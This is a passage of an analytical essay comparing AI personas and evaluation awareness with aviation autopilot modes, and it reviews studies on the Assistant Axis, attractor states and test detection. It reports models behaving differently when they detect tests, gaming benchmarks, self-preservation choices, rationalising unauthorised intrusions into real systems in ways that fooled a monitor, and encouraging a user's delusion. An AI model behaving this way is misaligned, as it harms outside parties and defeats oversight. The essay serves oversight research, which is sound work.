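The second view comes from research on models' activations. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter. Researchers can measure how far a model's activations extend in that direction, or steer the model by pushing them further. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes these vectors as patterns of activity that control a model's traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found vectors for four traits within the first 0.22 percent of OLMo-3's pretraining, and these vectors still steered the model after post-training.

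A persona vector works like a dial. If a model has many of these vectors and each can take any value, its personas form a continuous space with no obvious boundaries between them.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped such a space in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another model to help draw up a list of 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, with five prompts for each. Under each prompt, the model answered 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 responses per role. A second model picked out the responses that fitted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for those responses at a layer halfway through the network. Each role thus became a point in the space of activations. (Some roles became two points, because the model sometimes played them fully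 and sometimes while still calling itself an AI.)

Lu and colleagues then found the directions along which the points varied most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. Characters such as bard, ghost and leviathan lay towards one end, while evaluator, reviewer and consultant lay towards the other. The model's ordinary behaviour, when it was given no role, lay almost at the consultant end. Along the other leading directions, it lay much nearer the middle.

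To measure how far a model is from its default, Lu and colleagues took the average activations for its ordinary behaviour and subtracted the average for all the roles it played fully. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. It seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. When they used it to steer models that had only been pretrained, the models more often continued "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and less often described a religious purpose. Post-training apparently built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters already present in the pretrained model.

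However, an axis does not prove that personas are continuous. The method would also find an axis for a camera with a photo mode and a video mode, but all the points would sit at its two ends. If personas are continuous, models' responses should also fall between the ends. The role points can't show whether they do, because each is an average of up to 1,200 responses and could hide two distinct patterns.

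Lu and colleagues tested steering along the axis with 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, models typically took on the job but still identified themselves as an AI. Steering them away from the Assistant made them drop that identity more often. Qwen, playing a debugger, gave its name as Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience. With still stronger steering, it prayed to "the god of the code". Strong steering also turned Llama and Gemma mystical or theatrical. The researchers varied the steering strength continuously, and the share of responses with a new identity changed with it. But each response still needed an identity, and there is none halfway between Qwen and Alex Carter. At least some parts of a persona are therefore all-or-nothing, even if the steering towards them is gradual.

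### Which conversations move a model

Persona drift is a gradual departure from the character that developers intended. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, something like therapy, and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

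The models stayed within the Assistant's usual range in the coding and writing conversations but drifted well away from it in the other two kinds. All three models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user. None of the simulated users was trying to break the model's safeguards.

Individual messages showed the same divide. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept a model near the Assistant's end of the axis. Responses were furthest from that end after messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, disclosed emotional distress, or asked for writing in a particular voice. So individual messages in a writing session could move the model away from the Assistant's end, even though writing sessions as a whole did not.

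Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. They could predict 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next response's position from the meaning of that message alone, but only 10 percent of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous response. If they are right, a persona has little of the persistence of a mode like that of Degani's cruise control, which kept its stored speed for ten miles.

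The figures don't quite establish this, because consecutive messages in a conversation tend to be alike. A distressed user usually stays distressed, so the latest message also carries information about all the earlier ones. A direct test would be to send the same message after different conversations and compare the responses.

One of their case studies comes closer to such a test. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice in that role. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. The model's activations returned to the Assistant's range, and when the user asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. The instruction to play the broker was still in the context, and nobody had told the model to stop. For the user, this was much like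 an indirect transition, except that the user had no rule to look up that would explain the change.

Drift also made harmful behaviour more likely. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an innocent question, then a harmful request. The further its first response lay from the Assistant's end of the axis, the more often it complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Angel and demon lay about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied more often, so a position on the axis doesn't identify the character.

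### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by putting a limit on the activations. At chosen layers, and for every token, they changed the activations h according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − c, 0)

where v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and c is the lowest position allowed. Suppose that v has length one and c is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 in the direction of the Assistant and brings the position back to 5. Unlike ordinary steering, this leaves a model alone until it drifts too far. They call the method activation capping, and the best value for c turned out to be roughly the Assistant's average position.

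The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a harmful character and then ask it for something harmful. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent, and scores on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. Many harmful responses still got through, because without capping the prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models. A model that complied 70 percent of the time would still comply about 28 percent of the time after a 60 percent cut. The researchers chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these same tests, so the effect on new prompts might be smaller.

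Capping also helped in conversations that went wrong without any such prompt. In one, a user became convinced that they were uncovering a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality," while the capped model was more measured and did not encourage the delusion. In another, a user in distress spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea without capping, but with capping it treated the message as a sign of serious distress. The researchers replayed the original user's messages in both cases, though a real user might have responded differently to a better reply.

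An instructed persona depends on text in the context, but software enforces the cap whatever the context contains, which makes capping more like an enforced mode. However, the cap only sets a minimum position along one direction, so it doesn't rule out specific actions as a harness does when it blocks a tool. The evidence is also limited to conversations between simulated users and models that are well behind today's best and didn't reason before answering. A coding agent might stay near its default, since coding conversations did, but a 15-turn chat is much shorter than many agents' jobs.

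### One personality, four settings

An agent with a fixed personality prompt can be friendly in one task and stubborn in the next. Its persona may have changed, or the same persona may be responding to a different situation. The definition of a persona in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) allows for the second possibility. A person who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays constant. The persona and the situation together predict the behaviour.

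Psychologists have a similar account of human personality, called Whole Trait Theory, which builds on work that William Fleeson published in 2001. It treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An extravert is sometimes quiet and an introvert sometimes talkative, but the extravert is more talkative on average. The variation around a person's average also has causes, including their goals, their beliefs and the people they are with.

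Suppose two people's talkativeness varies from moment to moment on a scale from 1 to 7. The more extraverted one averages 4.5 and the other 3.5, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. If we observe each of them at one random moment, the more extraverted person will seem less talkative about 24 percent of the time. If we average 16 independent moments for each, this happens only about 0.2 percent of the time. The trait is real and measurable, but a single observation is a poor guide to it, whereas a mode display needs to be read only once.

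*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) applied the theory to language-model agents. Each agent received a prompt that set one of five standard personality traits high or low, then dealt with a neutral partner in four settings. It answered friendly questions, negotiated a refund with a seller, agreed with a partner on which artworks to rescue from a fire, and comforted someone in distress.

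The agents' choice of words hardly depended on the setting. On a standard word-counting measure, agents prompted for high agreeableness scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive-emotion words in all four settings, and those prompted for low agreeableness scored 4.6 or 4.7. When another model rated the agents' personalities from the transcripts, the differences were clearer in the friendly questions and the artwork task than in the negotiation and the emotional conversation.

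Behaviour varied more. Agents high in agreeableness reached agreement in 20 percent of negotiations and 90 percent of artwork discussions, against 0 and 70 percent for those low in it. The effect of neuroticism, a tendency to be anxious and moody, differed between the two tasks. Anxious agents agreed less often than calm ones in the negotiation (0 against 10 percent) but more often in the artwork task (90 against 30 percent). All these rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per condition, so the difference between anxious and calm agents in the negotiation may be a single deal.

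Han and colleagues interpret the variation as adaptation to each setting, not inconsistency. Their results fit that interpretation, since the differences follow the demands of the tasks, but averages can't confirm it. An agent that responds stably to situations, always giving way over artworks and always holding firm over refunds, could produce the same kind of averages as one that gives way at random, only more often over artworks. To tell them apart, researchers would have to repeat each situation many times and measure how much the behaviour varies within it.

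A persona can behave differently in different situations and still be a mode. The A320's open descent mode, for example, is a rule for responding to speed, so the aircraft raises its nose at some moments and lowers it at others. Engineers wrote that rule down. The nearest equivalent for a persona is the question that Marks and colleagues recommend, "What would the Assistant do?", which a supervisor can answer only by imagining a person of that character.

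### Where long conversations end

In a long conversation, a model may settle into a pattern of behaviour that nobody asked for. If a system moves towards the same pattern from many starting points, that pattern is called an attractor. If one model had several attractors, they would be good candidates for modes.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had two copies of the same model argue opposite sides of 20 topics, from zoos to the death penalty, for 20 turns each. They converted every response into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic. The paper gives the number of models as seven in the abstract, ten in the description of the method, and eight in the table of results. One of those eight, Claude Opus 4.5, debated for only 10 turns.

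The debates started close together and ended in different regions for different models. To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between a model's final responses and those of its nearest neighbour, and divided it by the spread of the model's own final responses. They take a score above 1 to mean that the model's end region is separate from its neighbour's. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

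But the score can never be less than 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Dividing by the first spread gives 1 plus a number that can't be negative. Two models with identical end regions would each score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

Other results support the separation better. The squared distance between the centres for Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.078, roughly seven times what chance would produce with 20 topics per model. Repeated runs of selected debates also ended in similar regions, and the models still separated when neither copy had a side to defend.

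It is less clear whether these regions are attractors. If they were, debates on different topics should draw closer together as they go on. From start to end, the spread across topics shrank for three of the eight models and grew for the other five. The end point also depends on the partner. When two different models debated, their final responses were on average 24 percent closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, and its partners commented on the conversation itself more often, as Haiku does.

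The best-known example of an attractor comes from Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping, Anthropic reported in 2025 that when copies of this model talked to each other, more than 90 percent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied in a slightly more positive tone than the other had used, and the effect built up over many turns.

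*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar test with many models. Each model talked to a copy of itself for 30 turns from each of five opening prompts, and its end states were roughly consistent across prompts. In one exchange, both copies ended up repeating "Grades are local." But all five prompts invited the model to talk freely about anything, so the starting points were similar. A commenter also questioned the results for Claude Opus 4.5 because the copies seemed to know at once that they were two AIs, which suggested that the test had used different instructions from the ones stated.

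All these studies find at most one typical end region per model, so they do not show that any single model has several regimes. Models can differ in where they end up even if each has only one regime, just as two types of aircraft can cruise at different speeds even if each has only one cruise mode.

Looking for several regimes requires starting the same model from many contexts and seeing whether it ends up in distinct states. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) tried something like this with DeepSeek-V3, giving it 1,000 long conversations from a public dataset, each ending with a request to express whatever part of it felt "most alive right now". The replies fell into five clusters. A simple statistical model could partly predict the cluster from the conversation alone, scoring 0.505 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

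These clusters may just reflect what the conversations were about, rather than regimes of the model. One contained sensual language, and about a fifth of the conversations bordered on pornography. Another consisted of replies in languages other than English. A commenter also suspected that the unusual final question had produced the clusters, and proposed asking a very different one to see whether the same clusters appeared. The experiment also didn't test whether a model in one cluster stays there, or behaves differently on its next task, which a supervisor would need to know.

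### What an earlier persona leaves behind

A persona may keep influencing a model after it is told to switch to another, whereas an aircraft's old mode normally stops governing it once the pilot changes modes. In *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small text-and-image model, one personality for a round of conversation, then told it to adopt the opposite one. The model then filled in a standard personality questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5.

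With no personality prompt, the model scored 4.0 for openness, which covers curiosity and imagination. When prompted for low openness from the start, it scored 1.0. When it had first played a highly open character, the same prompt lowered its score only to 2.3. After a switch, the model generally expressed the second personality more weakly, though usually still in the right direction.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the earlier and later personalities jointly shape the model's behaviour. But any earlier conversation may weaken a new instruction, whatever character the model was playing. A neutral first round, followed by the prompt for low openness, would show how much of the difference comes from the old persona. The result also comes from one small model's answers to a personality questionnaire, and those answers may not match its actions.

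Traces of an earlier persona could remain because the old instructions and replies are still in the context, and the model draws on them for every new token. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it has 64,000 separate links to what it computed for the previous 100. A new persona instruction adds to this material without removing any of it. Starting a new conversation would remove it, unless the harness carries some of it over in memory.

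Personas can also fade when the user wants them to stay. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models lost much of a persona set by a prompt within a few turns, as their attention to the prompt declined. A prompt may also fail to set a persona at all. Jia and colleagues tried two methods of setting a personality by prompt. One worked on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but failed on LLaVA-v1.6-7B, and the other failed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A persona can therefore be partly in effect, whereas an A320 pilot who selects a descent mode, even the wrong one, doesn't have to wonder whether it is only partly engaged.

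### Personas and the classical assumptions

Personas share one important property with modes: many behaviours change together. Jia and colleagues saw this even with single traits. A prompt for high extraversion raised their model's agreeableness from 4.0 to 4.8 and its openness by the same amount. A supervisor who recognises a persona can therefore guess at behaviour they haven't yet seen. Personas fit the four assumptions of the classical account less well.

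The first is that there are few modes. The 275 roles in the Assistant Axis study were only a sample, and a user can invent another in a sentence. The space has far fewer dimensions than roles, but the number of personas can still be large. With only three settings per dimension, 4 dimensions give 81 combinations, and 19 give more than a billion.

Developers designed at least part of the Assistant, using documents such as Anthropic's constitution. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many people's writing, along with values its developers never intended. The other personas come from the training text, and nobody specified what a model should do while presenting them.

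Transitions between personas follow patterns but not defined rules. Therapy-like conversations tend to move a model away from the Assistant and practical questions tend to bring it back, but no document specifies how many messages this takes. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing personas, which they call a router. For instance, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention. A router would be the closest thing in a model to a mode selector, although no engineer would have designed it. They don't think current evidence settles whether routers exist.

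Developers with access to a model's activations can calculate its position on the Assistant Axis after every response and display it. This would help a supervisor notice that the model had left its usual range, but not whether its persona was now closer to an angel or a demon.

The Assistant is the best candidate for a mode. It has a name and a designer, models start in it by default, and ordinary requests can bring them back to it. But its boundary is blurry. Lu and colleagues set their limit at the Assistant's average position because that gave the best balance between safety and performance, not because they found a boundary there.

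## Does an agent behave differently when it believes it is being tested?

Personas blend into one another, but an agent could have two distinct patterns of behaviour, one for when it believes it is being tested and one for when it believes its situation is real. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during those tests. If training has given language models something similar, it is the strongest candidate for a mode that nobody designed. The supervisor could not see which pattern was active, because that would depend on what the model infers from its context. Testing would not reveal the second pattern either, since it appears only when the model believes its situation is real.

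Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Here, a model "believes" it is being tested if its outputs or activations indicate that it treats its situation as a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. To have a test mode, a model must change its behaviour when it recognises a test.

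### How well models recognise a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell a test from real use. They showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which kind each was. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

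Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, a model answered up to five questions from a list of 20, such as whether a user or an evaluator would receive the output. The transcript's rating was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

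Some of this skill has little to do with testing. Which model wrote a real-use transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in ratings, and every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic. The answers also depended on the question. On two benchmarks built from realistic work, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5 percent of transcripts as tests when asked why they were made, but over 89 percent when asked where they came from. Both answers may be reasonable, since a benchmark can copy a real task, but the difference suggests that the model has no single value for "test" that a display could show.

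These scores are closer to an upper limit than to everyday behaviour, because the question raises the possibility of a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty without asking about testing. Another model checked the answers and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of those from each model. Models remark on being tested far more often in other tests. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

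A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a supervisor who reads an agent's reasoning may miss its belief that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues found a direction for test awareness in models' activations by comparing 16 pairs of prompts that differed in phrases such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator". At each model's best layer, a prompt's position along this direction separated tests from real conversations with a score above 0.7. But the position hardly predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

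### What happens when experimenters change the belief

The simplest way to strengthen a model's belief that it is being tested is to tell it so. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without this line and 7 percent of runs with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the line lowered the share only from 57 to 53 percent.

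The result is tentative, as peralice stresses, and comes from a single environment. The line also both announces a test and hints that good behaviour is what counts. Announcing instead that the benchmark measures speed would help to separate the two effects. The change also did not extend to everything the model did. Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark, and peralice found that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

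Steering can change a model's belief that it is being tested without adding words to the prompt. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards test awareness lowered its rate of self-preserving choices from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. Steering it away from test awareness had almost no effect. This difference would make sense if the model seldom suspected a test without steering, and under 1 percent of its unsteered answers contained words suggesting that it did.

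Training can produce a test mode. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then steered it until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. It is less clear whether ordinary training also produces a test mode. Heidari and colleagues review conflicting evidence. One group inserted remarks about testing into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on benchmark behaviour. Another found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and a third found that they reduced covert actions. The groups studied different models and behaviours, so all three findings may be correct.

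An agent's belief that it is being tested does not always improve its behaviour. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a counterexample from a benchmark for finding obscure facts online. Heidari and colleagues count two problems out of 1,266 in which the model gave up on ordinary searching, worked out which benchmark it was in and decrypted the answers. A test can make an agent more cautious if it thinks somebody is watching, or more reckless if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

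Published figures often leave out the direction of the effect. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not report whether the awareness made those choices safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Anthropic's constitution asks its models to behave the same whether or not they think they are being tested, and these figures can't show how far the models depart from that standard.

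### Four exercises on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents and seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each. Each model had an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts said that it had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the internet open, and the models gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to real organisations. (Testers at the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. They had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.)

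The models differed in how they described their situation.

| Model | Usual description of the outside systems | What stopped it in later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | A plain statement that the system was real |
| Internal research model | A sealed replica of the internet | The same statement, placed in its own reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A notice from the operator forbidding access |
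| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Not tested |

Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped only when it recognised the name of a real company. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own exercise impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, but another configuration fault prevented it.

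In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that reading and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning.

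The clearest support comes from a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the output of each tool call from the incident without the rest of the context. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly called the evidence real after only 1 percent of its actions, and called it part of the simulation after 72 percent. The comparison isn't quite even, because the copies were asked to judge the evidence and the original model was not. This difference could explain why the original model often ignored the issue, but not why it so often reached the opposite conclusion.

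### When the machine is wrong about the world

In the classical account, the machine is in a definite mode and the supervisor is mistaken about which one. In these incidents, the mistake was about the world outside the machine. The people running the exercises wrongly thought the models had no internet access, and the models got the same mistaken belief from their prompts.

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and its supervisors would have agreed. A display that read "simulation" would have matched both views, so there was no mode confusion.

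The nearest equivalent in aviation is a failed sensor, which can make an autopilot respond correctly to a false altitude reading. An engineer can fit a second sensor and compare the readings. These models, however, received good evidence and explained it away. More evidence would not have been enough, because Mythos 5 treated signs that the situation was real as evidence that the simulation was elaborate.

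The same reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a model that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript when the reasoning was included, but about half when Anthropic removed it.

Opus 4.7 shows that correctly believing the target is real may not help either. When Anthropic paused its transcript and questioned it, it identified the target as a real company 89 percent of the time and claimed to have permission 75 percent of the time. In reruns, it acted against the real system in 69 percent of cases. Adding a record of a business that had existed for years barely changed this rate, at 67 percent, while adding a notice on the system that prohibited access cut it to 23 percent. Its behaviour depended on whether it believed it was authorised, so a supervisor would have needed to track that belief rather than whether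 it thought it was in a test.

### A switch or a slope?

The experiments on Mythos 5 let us compare what the model said it believed with what it did. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

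Behavior seems to change at a threshold close to certainty, since it stayed the same when expressed doubt rose sharply but changed almost completely after a plain statement. However, Anthropic tried only a few kinds of evidence, and a steep but smooth curve could also fit the results.

The model's stated belief changed both gradually and suddenly. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of answers. About 180 actions later, the figure was about 15 percent, and it eventually fell to nearly zero. Then the harness compacted the context for a second time, and the resulting shorter account of what had already happened caused the figure to jump to about 40 percent, without any new evidence about the internet.

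The division seems cleaner in simulated versions of the exercise. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of its situation as fake. If that belief determines how the model acts, this is close to an operating mode. But a model that is already pursuing its task may conclude that the situation is fake to justify continuing. A display of the model's belief would then show a supervisor a rationalisation for the behaviour instead of its cause.

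### Ordinary sensitivity to context

A model can behave differently in any two contexts, so a difference between tests and real use doesn't by itself show that it has a separate operating mode for tests. Test prompts tend to be tidy and self-contained, and are often multiple-choice, and a model may respond to those features without representing the situation as a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this fragility and contrasts it with strategic dependence, where the agent uses signs of a test to pursue different objectives in different contexts.

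Evidence from activations is open to the same objection. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. When another model rewrote real messages in benchmark format, the classifier labelled 94.5 percent of them as tests. After training on examples in which format did not reveal the answer, it made this mistake only 7.2 percent of the time. This classifier may still have learned to recognise particular datasets, since all its tests in conversational format came from one collection. The result does not rule out awareness in the model, but it shows that a classifier can easily seem to detect a belief about being tested when it is detecting format.

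Even when a model genuinely believes it is being tested, that belief may be part of a broader habit of working out what the reader wants. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20B with features associated with flattery raised test awareness about as much as steering it with features associated with scheming. A model that adjusts to every audience would also adjust to evaluators, without having a special mode for them.

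One experiment could separate these explanations. Suppose that a tidy layout and an implausible company name each raise a model's belief in a test to 80 percent. If the belief works like a mode, the agent's behaviour should change equally in both cases, because once we know the belief, the cue that produced it should tell us nothing more:

P(behaviour | belief, cue) = P(behaviour | belief)

If the layout halves the rate of unrequested deletions and the company name has no effect, the agent is responding to the cues. The experiment needs to measure whether the agent believes it is being tested without mentioning testing to it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) offers a possible tool, a model trained to output a marker when it infers that it is being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning.

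Testers could also gradually strengthen the agent's belief that it is being tested and record cheating, refusals and unrequested deletions at every step. If all three changed over the same narrow range, regardless of how the prompts were worded, that would be good evidence for a regime. If they changed at different points, as answers did under repeated assertions, ordinary sensitivity would be the better explanation.

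Signs that its situation was real changed what Mythos 5 said about the situation but not what it did. So if we take its statements as the measure of belief, its behavior did not change when its belief did. A reminder of the exercise's limits, with no mention of whether anything was real, stopped it in 90 percent of reruns. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, the model stopped in only 40 percent.

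## Can a supervisor be confused about modes that do not exist?

Suppose a programmer watches an agent ask for permission before each of its first ten deletions and concludes that it is in a careful mode. The agent then deletes the eleventh file without asking. The harness has no careful mode, and the model was likely, but not certain, to ask each time. The programmer is as surprised as a pilot whose autopilot has changed mode, even though the agent had no mode to change.

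A programmer who believes an agent has a mode that it lacks isn't mode-confused in the narrow sense, because there is no actual mode to be wrong about. The mistake can count as mode confusion under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, which compares what the user expects with what the machine may do. The distinction affects the remedy, because a pilot who has lost track of the mode can check the display, but a better display can't show the programmer a mode that the agent doesn't have.

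### Why people expect modes

People seem to start out expecting agents to follow fixed rules. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research on an agentic assistant for finding information, whose users commonly expected it to choose tools by rigid rules, such as decision trees or database lookups, rather than by probability. Someone who expects rules can easily see one in a short run of similar actions. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of asking before each deletion, and each decision is independent, it will ask before ten deletions in a row about 35 percent of the time.

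Experience may not correct the mistake. *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of language models in the workplace, reports that the machine still surprised people after repeated use. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), in discussing how users treat these systems as if they were people, suggests one reason: users' mental models persist despite contradictory evidence that would otherwise make them reconsider how reliable the tool is.

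Agents do have habits that a user could learn. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) described agents' behavior along 23 dimensions, such as when an agent asks the user questions. They then had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each. When a user wanted to limit a child's tablet use, for example, Claude asked about the device, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking. In an earlier test on other tasks, a simple classifier used these dimensions to identify which of two models had produced a run, and it was right 92.2 percent of the time.

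These habits are averages over many tasks. In the same test, two runs of one model on a task agreed only slightly more than runs of two different models, by 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, so one run is weak evidence about the next. Models in the same family also don't always share habits. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, average similarity was 0.93 among the GPT-5.6 models and 0.77 among the Claude models, with Opus and Haiku especially far apart. A user who had learned what to expect from Opus could easily be wrong about Haiku.

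### Six features that confuse pilots

In 1997, Leveson's group listed six design features that can lead to mode confusion: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect transitions, missing feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. Rodriguez and colleagues, including Leveson, illustrated some of them with a largely invented example of an aircraft descending along a planned path.

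If the aircraft goes more than five knots too fast, a screen shows "ADD DRAG", and the pilot has to apply the speed brakes. If it still exceeds the speed limit 750 feet above the altitude where the limit applies, the automation displays a message about the speed limit, changes to an overspeed mode and levels the aircraft. Once the speed is three knots below the limit, the automation clears the message and resumes the descent. The pilot commands neither change, and the mode display stays the same throughout, so the example combines indirect transitions with missing feedback.

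The behaviour is also inconsistent. If the aircraft flies five knots too slow, the screen shows "REDUCE DRAG". This looks like the opposite of the first message, but the pilot doesn't have to do anything, because the automation adds thrust by itself at ten knots below the target.

Other machines illustrate the remaining features. The A320's window was an ambiguous interface because it showed both angles and vertical speeds. Bredereke and Lankenau mention an MD-88 whose captain adjusted the vertical speed, which had the unintended side effect of disarming the mode that would have levelled the aircraft off at its target of 5,000 feet. The aircraft climbed past that height. Their wheelchair limits its driver's authority by blocking joystick commands that would cause a collision.

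Agents have counterparts to most of these features. Ambiguity can affect the model as well as the supervisor. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that started a second agent to do part of a job. The harness gave the second agent a copy of the first one's context and then a message telling it to treat the next user message as its task. The second agent ignored that instruction, followed the copied instructions as if they were its own, and tried to start more agents.

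Feedback is often missing too. Song and colleagues found that models from Qwen and Google often filled gaps in a request without stating their assumptions. A user who relies on public transport might book a room based on a travel plan and only then discover that the plan assumes a car. The system can also limit a user's authority, for example when Claude Code's classifier blocks an action the user wanted.

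*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that fixes a bug and, as a side effect, removes an unrelated function from the program. The MD-88's side effect changed the machine's own configuration, and agents have side effects of that kind too. For example, a user who mentions their distress while asking for help may move the model away from its usual persona.

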